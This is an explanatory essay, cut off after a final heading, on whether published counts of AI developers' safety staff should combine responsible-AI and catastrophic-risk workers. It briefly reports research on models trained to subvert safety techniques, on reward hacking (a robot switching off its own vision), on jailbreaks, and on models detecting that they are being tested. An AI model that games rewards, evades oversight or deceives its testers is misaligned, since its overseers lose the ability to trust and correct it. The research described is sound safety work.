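# Responsible-AI and Fairness Staff in Counts of AI Developers' Safety Resources

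## What responsible-AI teams and catastrophic-risk teams do

AI developers employ people to stop their systems from doing harm. Responsible-AI teams work on fairness, privacy, transparency, ethics review and internal governance, mostly to address harms from products in use. Catastrophic-risk teams try to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, such as help with building weapons, major cyberattacks, or a system its makers can no longer control.

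Outsiders tend to want a single number for how many people at a company work on safety. A narrow count covers only catastrophic-risk safety, a responsible-AI count covers only responsible AI, and a combined total adds the two. People in both fields have objected to including responsible-AI staff in the safety figure, and it's hard to judge their objections without knowing roughly what the staff do.

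### Responsible-AI work

A fairness researcher measures whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible-AI work in companies. The review uses "fairness testing" to mean checking whether a system produces systematically different outcomes across demographic or social groups, then finding and reducing the causes.

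Suppose a company sells a model that screens job applications. The researcher runs 1,000 qualified applicants from each of two groups through the model and counts the wrongful rejections. If the model rejects 50 people in one group and 120 in the other, the overall error rate of 8.5% looks tolerable but hides the difference between 5% and 12%. The researcher spends the rest of the week finding out why the rates differ. The training data may have held few successful applicants from the group with the higher rate, or the model may be relying on postcodes. The researcher tries a fix, measures again (fewer wrongful rejections can mean more wrongful acceptances), and explains the result to the product team.

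In the older studies that Deng and colleagues read, employees often tested for bias on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Studies published since 2023 describe in-house procedures and specialised jobs. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what practitioners report about their employers. According to the interviews, user-experience researchers and programme managers do some of the work, so a count based on job titles containing "fairness" would miss them.

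An ethics reviewer works case by case. When a product team proposes a use of AI or a release, the reviewer asks who could get hurt, what safeguards exist and what has to change before launch. Microsoft sends its higher-risk cases through a process called Sensitive Uses review, which its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes as "hands-on counseling." One such review, of a memory feature, dealt mainly with privacy and security. Some cases end in refusal. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that Microsoft had turned down a request from a local police department in California.

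According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company supported more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and separately reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release. That is an average of about nine Sensitive Uses reviews and close to fifty release reviews a week.

A governance officer writes the rules that reviewers and product teams apply, turning principles such as "fairness" into requirements engineers can comply with. Officers spend most of the week reading law, drafting, and getting other departments to agree. For the latest rewrite of its internal Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws and consulted over 80 employees from more than 30 teams.

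Microsoft's new Standard has core requirements that apply everywhere and extra ones for particular scenarios, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). The company wrote the requirements so that teams who follow them meet the expectations in its Frontier Governance Framework. That document is Microsoft's frontier safety framework, the usual term for a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. An officer with a responsible-AI title may therefore work on rules for both emotionally sensitive chatbots and loss of control.

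### Catastrophic-risk safety

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, even when it becomes more capable than they are. Anthropic's undated job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives a good picture of the work. The team's topics include "scalable oversight" (keeping a model honest on tasks where people can no longer easily check its answers) and "AI control" (keeping a system harmless even in unfamiliar or adversarial conditions). Team members also build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to misbehave, to study how the misbehaviour arises.

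In one project described in the advertisement, the researcher trains a language model to subvert one of the company's own safety techniques and measures how often it succeeds. A high success rate means the technique needs work. The researcher spends most of the week programming and running experiments, and some of it writing papers. This routine is probably closer to the fairness researcher's than either of them would expect.

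Some of the work on Anthropic's list is not catastrophic-risk safety. The team studies model welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, which fits neither kind of work as defined here. It also works on defences against "jailbreaks", which are users' attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and a good defence may block a request for racist abuse as well as one for a nerve agent. A narrow count that includes the whole team therefore includes some hours that don't strictly qualify.

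An evaluator tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a critique of how the safety field draws its boundaries, notes that frontier safety frameworks converge on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. These dangers determine what the evaluator tests for. For cyber capability, the evaluator might build a practice network with known weaknesses, have the model try to break in many times, and record how far it gets. For weapons, the evaluator usually uses questions and laboratory problems written with specialists to learn how much the model adds to what a person could find without it.

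Test results depend on whether the safeguards are on, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to answer. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, asked Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails.

The evaluator then compares the results with the framework's thresholds. In an entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which developers describe their practices, Microsoft commits to further review and mitigation before deploying any model it assesses as high or critical risk. It also commits to pausing development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

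### Where the two came from

Fairness research began with systems that people were already using. Silva traces it to studies of face analysis, web search, and a health-care algorithm that too rarely referred Black patients for extra care. Researchers developed the subject academically around venues such as the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They generally hold that harm arises from how and where people build and use a system, and that examining the model alone won't reveal it.

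The technical agenda for AI safety dates largely from 2016. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom had already argued that a superintelligent machine could end humanity. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave machine-learning researchers something they could experiment on. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

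- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping, though not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
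- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security but were discussing "another class of problem", namely accidents. This distinction differs from today's division between responsible-AI and catastrophic-risk staff, because the accidents they discussed included minor ones, such as a robot breaking a vase. They also thought that talk of extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems to real-world cases. The 2016 agenda therefore gives only weak support for restricting "safety" to catastrophic risks.

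Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But by their scoring, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used key terms from both fields.

Employers further blur the line between responsible-AI and catastrophic-risk work. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) sorted 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 into seven occupations. The most common, with 24 postings, was a technical researcher working on "fairness, explainability, safety, alignment, privacy and auditability". These are shared roles, jobs whose hours serve both kinds of work, or at least the postings allow for that.

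### Headcount, full-time equivalents and denominators

Headcount is the number of people with some duty in an area, however little time they give it. Full-time equivalent (FTE) measures total working time in full-time jobs, so two half-time people make one FTE. The two measures can differ greatly in responsible-AI work. Rismani and Moon give the example of a director at a start-up who can spare only a "limited amount of time" for AI ethics, and who would count as one person by headcount but perhaps 0.1 FTE. The 80-odd employees who helped to rewrite Microsoft's Standard would add 80 to a headcount, but nobody outside the company knows their FTE total.

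A share also needs a numerator (the people of interest) and a denominator (the larger group they are compared with). Suppose a developer has 1,000 full-time employees, of whom 400 work on AI in some way, including 200 researchers. Twenty people work full time on catastrophic-risk safety and ten work full time on responsible AI. Another 30, among them lawyers and product managers, give responsible AI one day a week, which comes to 6 full-time equivalents (FTE). The combined total is 60 people by headcount but 36 in FTE.

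| Who is in the numerator | Divided by all staff (1,000) | Divided by AI staff (400) | Divided by research staff (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count: 20 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Combined total in FTE: 36 | 3.6% | 9% | 18% |
| Combined total by headcount: 60 | 6% | 15% | 30% |

Every cell describes the same company. Using the combined headcount instead of the narrow count triples the share. Dividing by research staff instead of all staff multiplies it by five, without changing who counts as safety staff. Here, the choice of denominator affects the share more than the decision about whether to count fairness work as safety.

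The 30% figure is also slightly misleading because the numerator includes lawyers, who are not among the 200 researchers in the denominator. A share only makes sense if the denominator includes everyone in the numerator. Responsible-AI staff often work in legal, policy or product departments, so a combined total usually needs a broader denominator. A count of only research scientists can use research staff as the denominator.

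Denominators also change over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that sales and related jobs grew over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Open roles aren't employees, but companies that advertise in these proportions will probably end up with a larger share of sales staff. If the imaginary developer hired 500 salespeople, its narrow share would fall from 2% to 1.3% even if no safety researchers left.

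### Who makes the counts

Companies publish figures about their own staff and procedures partly to reassure people. Microsoft openly calls its information sharing "a stabilizing signal for regulators, customers, and users alike". A company with that aim has reason to include responsible-AI staff in its safety headcount, because doing so makes the total larger.

Journalists use counts of safety staff to show an imbalance. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her figures as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, and objects that what the number measures is undefined. The definition matters here because Olson opens with AI's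 errors and its effects on mental health, which are harms from products in use. A narrow count would leave out many of the people who work on those harms.

Campaigners want a number they can hold a company to. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity", but no one can check whether it has done so without knowing how large the team was and who was on it. A combined total of responsible-AI and catastrophic-risk staff would be a poor measure, since a company could lose its alignment researchers, hire as many privacy reviewers, and report no change.

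Researchers count staff to see how fast a field is growing or to compare developers. A rough definition is enough for measuring growth, as long as it stays the same from year to year. Comparing developers is harder, because a fairness engineer at one company may have the same duties as a "safety" engineer at another. Some researchers count jobs for more practical reasons. Rismani and Moon wanted to tell employers whom to hire and universities what to teach, so they had little need to separate fairness from alignment.

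## Deciding whether to combine them: why both camps object

If a company announces "60 people working on AI safety" without breaking the number down, both camps will object. People who worry about catastrophic risk suspect that the figure includes staff who do nothing to reduce it, while people who work on fairness and ethics suspect that the company is using their colleagues to make another programme look bigger. Most of the published arguments on both sides are about research or public debate, so applying them to a headcount requires an inference, which is stronger for some arguments than for others.

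### The substitution argument

People on the catastrophic-risk side object that one kind of work can't stand in for the other:

1. An hour of fairness work doesn't lower the chance of a weapons disaster or of people losing control of an AI system.
2. Readers treat the number of safety staff as a rough measure of protection against those disasters.
3. A combined total adds in the fairness hours anyway.

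Therefore the total overstates the protection, and it hides how few people work on the largest harms.

Someone who thinks biased hiring software is worse than any speculative disaster could still agree that testing for bias won't stop a bioweapon. But many on this side also argue that the risks from advanced AI are worse than bias. Silva quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, calling superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

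The distinction behind the argument comes from people such as Andrew Critch, who wrote a long research agenda on preventing human extinction from AI. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from those of self-driving cars to those of superintelligences, while "existential safety" covers only risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction. Critch thinks it is a mistake to use the two terms as synonyms, even though a shared term might help build a coalition. In a forum comment, he said he had spent about five years pushing for "AI x-safety" as the name for the narrower field. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by a long-time member of the same community, also uses "x-safety" to avoid confusion.

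Critch was sorting research topics and doesn't discuss staff counts, but his distinction readily applies to them. The imaginary developer described earlier had 20 full-time people on catastrophic risk and the equivalent of 16 on responsible AI. Its combined total of 36 is 80% higher than its narrow count. If fairness work does nothing to prevent catastrophe, a reader who takes the 36 as a measure of protection against it is badly misled.

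Defenders of a combined total can reply that the hours do contribute something, because some methods and release controls serve both aims. Roytburg and Miller give two examples of methods. Safety researchers have developed interpretability techniques for examining how a model reaches its outputs, and a bias auditor could use them to find out why a model treats two groups differently. Ethics researchers' experience of involving affected people in design could help to settle whose values a more capable system should follow. Roytburg and Miller recommend these exchanges but don't measure how much work already transfers.

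Release controls are a more concrete case. According to Silva, most frontier safety frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, but NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Staff who maintain either framework plausibly do both safety and fairness work.

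This reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it. If a quarter of the developer's responsible-AI hours also lowered catastrophic risk, the company would have the equivalent of 24 people working on catastrophic risk, and the total of 36 would still overstate that number by 50%.

Critch himself offers a more surprising reply. He scored ten research areas for how much they help existential safety, and fairness did rather well. Six of the ten were:

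| Research area | What researchers try to do | Critch's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Establish who answers for the harm an AI system does | 8 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 |
| Fairness | Constrain a system so that its decisions meet some definition of "fair" | 6 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop a system doing unintended damage while it pursues a task | 4 |
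| Preference learning | Learn what people want, in a form a system can act on | 1 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Keep a system reliable when its surroundings change | 1 |

Critch ranks fairness above side effects and changed conditions, two of the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). He ranks preference learning near the bottom because companies will probably use it to sell products and advertising. He also thinks that progress on alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on rules. If he is right, a narrow count made up largely of alignment researchers overstates protection too.

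Critch bases his case for fairness on "governance demands", his term for social and political pressure on companies to produce or avoid some large effect. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not cause human extinction". A company can dismiss a demand as technically impossible as long as nobody knows how to meet it. Once researchers publish a workable method, that excuse becomes harder to use, and the public and legislators learn that they can make demands of AI companies and have them met. Critch therefore values fairness research partly as practice for the demands that matter most to him.

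The scores are, in his words, "entirely subjective", and they date from before ChatGPT. He also admits that most fairness researchers haven't had existential safety in mind. A staff count faces a further difficulty because the effect he describes depends on people outside the company learning that the problem is soluble. A fairness researcher who publishes a method might contribute this way, but one who spends the year fixing an unreleased product and tells nobody mostly doesn't. So it is too strong to say that fairness work does nothing about catastrophe, but the substitution argument only requires that an hour of it usually does much less than an hour spent on the problem directly, which seems right.

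### The scoping argument

Engineers have a different complaint about ethics work, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument and describe without taking a side. Its main premise is that ethics researchers often recommend things that engineers can't build. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be morally sound without indicating what to change in a model's architecture or training. To apply to a staff count, the argument also needs the premise that people should be counted only if their work changes how systems behave or which systems a company releases. If both premises hold, a combined total includes hours that protect nobody.

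Roytburg and Miller trace the complaint partly to Munn's 2023 paper *The uselessness of AI ethics*. Critch makes a milder version, observing that discussions of AI ethics often turn into debates about edge cases.

The complaint has some force against the vaguest recommendations, such as "Make the hiring tool inclusive," which don't tell a programmer what to do. But fairness researchers have for years been writing requirements that a programmer could act on, such as "Keep the rates at which the tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants from each group within two percentage points of each other." Their difficulty is that they have several precise definitions of fairness, and someone has to choose among them. Roytburg and Miller themselves propose a benchmark that would test whether a model resists jailbreaks while also meeting fairness constraints across groups, which only makes sense if engineers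 can state those constraints exactly.

Some ethics recommendations also don't need engineers. When Microsoft turned down a police department's request, its reviewers affected who got the technology without anyone changing the model.

Some catastrophic-risk work also fails the test of whether an engineer could act on the result. One example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and decisions are. Critch ranks it highest on his list for educational value but gives it 3 out of 10 for direct help. Anyone who excludes ethicists from the count for being too abstract should exclude these theorists too. The scoping argument therefore supports checking what particular people work on, but it doesn't do much to justify excluding one field.

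### The distraction argument

The best-known objection from the ethics side is that talk of future catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which these people must wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other examples. Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the field, sees talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the focus to be on known problems such as biased data and lost privacy. The view isn't confined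 to critics of the industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention.

Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they lobby for self-regulation; it lets companies steer public debate towards the future; and it leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.
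2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Therefore talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today.

To object to combined totals, a critic must also claim that a company can present the diverted effort as if it still served the people harmed now. The philosopher David Thorstad comes close to saying this. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise him, technology companies use existential risk to portray themselves as safety-focused, which reduces the pressure on them to fix nearer harms. A large "safety" headcount would help them portray themselves that way.

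Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the argument. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives dominated policy discussions in other industries long before talk of superintelligence, and tobacco and energy executives generally played risks down. Companies still react to immediate embarrassments, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline over biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

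The Newsom example is out of date, because he signed SB 53 in September 2025. Silva cites that law and a New York law on frontier models as evidence that political priorities have moved towards catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks.

Their more general reply is that attention isn't always zero-sum. Concern about extinction can make people more curious about what else might go wrong with AI, and ethics organisations have continued to attract funding. They concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about present harms might want a company to remove biased and toxic text from its training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this pointless.

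This reply works better for public debate than for staffing. A newspaper reader can worry about two things at once, but a manager who fills all ten vacancies with alignment researchers has none left for fairness researchers. The budget and both teams may grow over several years, but hiring within one year is close to zero-sum, and a combined total doesn't show how the manager divided the ten jobs.

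### What survey experiments found about distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance:

| Experiment | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February | 3,000 in the US |
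| Study 2 | May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| Study 3 | June | 4,800 in the US |

Each participant either saw no headlines or read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, a second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between groups would come from the content rather than the wording. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Only Study 3 asked for all three ratings in full.

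Reading about extinction didn't, on the whole, make people care less about bias, which is evidence against the distraction argument as applied to public opinion. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm didn't fall, and in Study 1 they rose by 0.18. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

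One result in Study 2 did point the other way. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the larger Study 3, the estimate was instead a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant in that study rated one statement per type of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated them all. Still, one result that narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in a larger study is weak evidence of distraction.

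The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" that existential stories distract people. A separate message test with 1,063 respondents, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), is consistent with that finding. Existential risk was the least effective theme at mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective.

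These studies measure public concern, not company budgets. Executives decide how many fairness researchers to hire, and they answer to investors and regulators and have heard far more about extinction than the five headlines used in the experiments. The findings about the public could be entirely correct even if a company quietly moved posts from fairness to alignment. They weaken the claim that ordinary people lose interest in bias when they hear about extinction, but they barely affect the claim about staffing.

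### The demotion argument

A fairness researcher might accept all of this and still not want to appear in the safety figure, because of what "safety" has come to mean:

1. AI developers and many policymakers now use "safety" mainly for catastrophic risk.
2. Managers and funders judge the work they file under a heading by how well it serves that heading's purpose.
3. Fairness work mostly serves another purpose.

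Therefore, when a company files fairness work under safety, the work ends up at the bottom of the list.

The word "safety" once had a broader meaning. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, pointed out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as part of safety. A year later, US Vice President Kamala Harris tried to keep that broad meaning in a speech that covered threats to "humanity as a whole" as well as to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observed that many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but was uneasy that the speech had tied policy to the phrase "safe AI".

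The frontier safety frameworks are better evidence than speeches, because companies act on them. Silva notes that most have no trigger for a model that works worse for Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. The omission also affects research, because the tests companies build for their frameworks influence which work gets funded and published. A fairness researcher on the safety team may therefore be measuring something that can never trigger a safeguard under the framework.

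The writers who have contributed to this argument don't all make the same claim. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that AI safety's technical agenda couldn't answer the critical questions. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar's research group explains this in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying an AI system together with the social systems around it. Their complaint is that safety has become too narrow, which supports the first step of the demotion argument more than its conclusion.

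Ahmed and colleagues (2023), whose work Silva draws on, describe AI safety as a community that shares methods, funders and a commitment to preventing catastrophe. They add that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Gebru and Torres (2024) go much further. According to Silva, they trace the movement's ideas about intelligence to early twentieth-century eugenicists, through a group of overlapping philosophies that includes transhumanism and longtermism.

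Silva and co-author Serena Oduro give the fullest theoretical version of this objection. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. Everyone else, and Black people above all, then counts as something less. Silva and Oduro think the boundaries of AI safety work the same way, because whoever draws them decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Slavery and colonialism were catastrophes by any ordinary standard. On this view, a definition of catastrophe that leaves out what continues to happen to Black people is a judgement about who matters, even if the people who wrote it think they are only ranking dangers by size.

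To their credit, Silva and Oduro turned the theory into predictions and stated what results would contradict them. One prediction was that researchers would describe racial harm as bias rather than a safety problem, even when a safety measure had caused it. For example, some filters for toxic language wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. In the conference papers Silva and Oduro analysed, researchers nearly always presented such findings as ethics.

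One reply is that people should change the definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions between them. Fairness work would then compete with bioweapons work on equal terms, and NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks show that a company can cover discrimination and weapons in the same document. But the demotion argument is a prediction about how managers will treat fairness work, so advice about how they should treat it doesn't answer the argument, and two unusual frameworks are weak evidence against it.

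Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the ideas came from, an idea's origins don't show what a particular company does with its fairness team in 2026. To find out, someone would have to check whether the team can delay a release and whether it keeps its budget after a merger with the safety team. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses process can stop a project and has nothing to do with superintelligence, so the frontier framework is not the only document with force inside a company.

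A reasonable worry remains that the two fields would be combined on unequal terms. Silva and Oduro object when safety researchers leave out racial harm, but they also warn that people could use their study to absorb research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". They would presumably welcome a company that let a fairness finding halt a release. A company that merely adds its fairness team to its safety headcount can report a larger number without giving the team anything.

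### The concealment argument

The last objection from the ethics side is that a combined count can hide cuts to responsible-AI staff. Suppose a company has 40 people on responsible AI and 20 on catastrophic risk, and a year later has 25 and 35. The total is 60 in both years, so the company can truthfully say that its safety staffing has held steady, although it has cut its responsible-AI staff by more than a third. If it hired five more alignment researchers, it could report growth despite those cuts.

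The premises are that one group can grow while the other shrinks and that a total doesn't show its parts. Lazar and Nelson gave a reason to think this happens when they wrote in 2023 that major AI companies were "purportedly" investing heavily in AI safety "even as they cut 'trust and safety' teams", which deal with harm from current systems. They hedged the claim about investment, and trust-and-safety teams overlap only partly with responsible AI, since much of their work is dealing with abusive users and content. The passage is better evidence that companies can favour one group over the other than that any of them has used a combined figure to hide it.

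A defender of the total can point out that separate figures are also open to abuse. A company that moves ten privacy engineers from "responsible AI" to "safety" on its organisation chart will report a cut in one and growth in the other, even though all ten are doing the same work. The combined total would correctly show no change. This is a good reason to publish the total alongside the separate figures, but not to publish it alone, because readers can calculate the total from the separate figures but not the reverse.

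Catastrophic-risk campaigners have just as much reason to make this objection, since a steady 60 could equally hide cuts to the alignment team.

### Why both camps could accept separate figures

The two camps reject the combined total for nearly opposite reasons. Critch's side fears that counting fairness staff makes the catastrophic-risk effort look bigger than it is, while the ethics side fears that counting catastrophic-risk staff inflates the effort on present harms, or that fairness work will lose its standing if it is listed under another field's name. Most of these writers were arguing about research and policy, and in the works discussed here none of them asks companies for a particular reporting format, though it's fairly clear what would meet their complaints.

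If the company with 40 responsible-AI staff and 20 catastrophic-risk staff publishes both numbers, readers can use the one they care about without agreeing on which harm is worse. Someone worried about bioweapons can look at the 20, while someone worried about biased hiring software can see that 40 people work on present harms and will notice if that figure falls to 25 next year.

Lazar and Nelson might be less satisfied, as might Roytburg and Miller, because they want the two kinds of work to come closer together and a table with two rows could reinforce the division. Whether it does depends on how the company uses the table. Fairness and alignment researchers can still share a project when their hours are reported separately.

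The labels will probably cause more trouble than the numbers. If the company calls its rows "safety" and "responsible AI", anyone persuaded by the demotion argument will also object that the catastrophic-risk team got the more prestigious word. "Catastrophic-risk safety" and "responsible AI" would be fairer names, and they would also suit Critch, who never wanted "safety" to refer only to existential catastrophe.

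## Deciding whether to combine them: the case for one total

A company that publishes separate figures still has to decide whether to add them up and call the sum "safety staff". Several arguments favor doing so, but they support different totals. Some would justify counting an entire fairness team, others only the hours its members spend on methods used in both fairness and safety work.

### Safety in the ordinary sense

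The simplest argument is that fairness work fits the usual meaning of "safety." An aircraft-safety engineer who looks for cracks and faulty sensors counts as safety staff, even though a crash kills hundreds of people rather than everyone. If a car's airbags protect tall drivers much better than short ones, the car has a safety defect. By the same reasoning, a hiring model that wrongly rejects one group more often than another is defective, and the person who finds the defect works on safety.

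In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) defend a broad definition of this kind. They see three problems with tying AI safety to existential risk. It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that safety is only about extinction, and cause people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures in general.

In November 2023 they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research to find out what safety researchers study. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search produced 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They dropped any that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use,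 which left 383.

The most common risk in those papers was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on blurred images or learns from wrong labels. Lack of monitoring was second and includes research on opaque models and some on privacy. The rarest of the eight types was "undesirable behaviour", where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the papers that discuss existential risk directly. They put most papers on misaligned goals under lack of control enforcement, the fourth most common type.

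This is good evidence that researchers have long used "safety" for ordinary failures. It's much weaker evidence about fairness, because the search had no term for fairness, bias or discrimination. The search could find a paper on unequal error rates only if the paper also used one of the safety words, and discrimination isn't one of the eight types. The review also left out most preprints and all forum discussions, where a lot of work on catastrophic risk appears, so it probably understates that work too.

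The broad definition, under which safety means preventing any harm from a product, also covers staff who do neither responsible-AI work nor catastrophic-risk safety. An engineer who stops a classifier from failing on blurred photographs is one example, and she is typical of the people whose papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. Security engineers and the staff who deal with abusive users also belong in the count. If the imaginary developer has the equivalent of 45 such people, its safety total is 81 rather than 36. The broad definition justifies counting whole responsible-AI teams, but a company that uses it to include them and leaves out the other 45 is applying it inconsistently.

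Even the Future of Life Institute treats present harms as part of safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on "Current Harms" and "Existential Safety", among other things, and then gives each company an overall grade. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+. It got a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. The index publishes all three grades, so readers can see how the company did on each kind of safety as well as overall.

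### Methods that serve both

A defender of one total might instead argue that the two groups work on the same problems. Roytburg and Miller match transparency research in AI ethics with interpretability research in AI safety, because both deal with models that nobody can see into. They also match accountability with scalable oversight, since both depend on people being able to supervise complex systems reliably.

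Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. A transparency researcher wants the applicant to get a reason she can understand and challenge. An interpretability researcher wants to know which computations inside the model led to the refusal. If he discovers that the model infers her ethnicity from her postcode, his finding helps both the applicant and the transparency researcher. The same technique might reveal whether a more advanced model can detect that it is being tested, which matters a great deal to people who worry about deception.

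But some of the work doesn't transfer. A colleague who writes a clear letter explaining how to appeal improves transparency, but nobody learns about the model's internals from it. A diagram of those internals that only a few specialists can read won't help the applicant much.

Accountability and scalable oversight are less closely related. Accountability researchers ask who should answer for a harm: the bank, the company that sold it the model, or the loan officer who clicked "refuse". Scalable oversight means checking the model's work. Both will fail if the person in charge approves whatever the model produces. Still, a lawyer who drafts a liability clause isn't helping anyone supervise a superhuman system. Critch gave accountability a high score, but he was scoring fields of research rather than jobs.

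Roytburg and Miller found key terms from both fields in only 9.5% of the papers they analysed, but about half of the authors with more than one paper had used terms from both across their work. An author who writes one paper on bias and another on deception counts towards that half without having combined the subjects. The most likely explanation is that many researchers work in both fields, mostly on separate projects, although keyword matching will miss a paper that helps both fields but uses the vocabulary of only one.

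If company researchers behave in the same way, most of their hours can be assigned to one category or the other, and the overlap argument applies only to the rest. Suppose the developer's responsible-AI staff total 16 FTE and spend 2 of those on interpretability tools that the alignment researchers also use. There is a good case for counting those 2 FTE as catastrophic-risk safety, but being in the same department is not a reason to count the other 14.

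The total has a practical advantage here, since the 2 count once whichever side they belong on, so nobody has to decide.

### Small harms that add up

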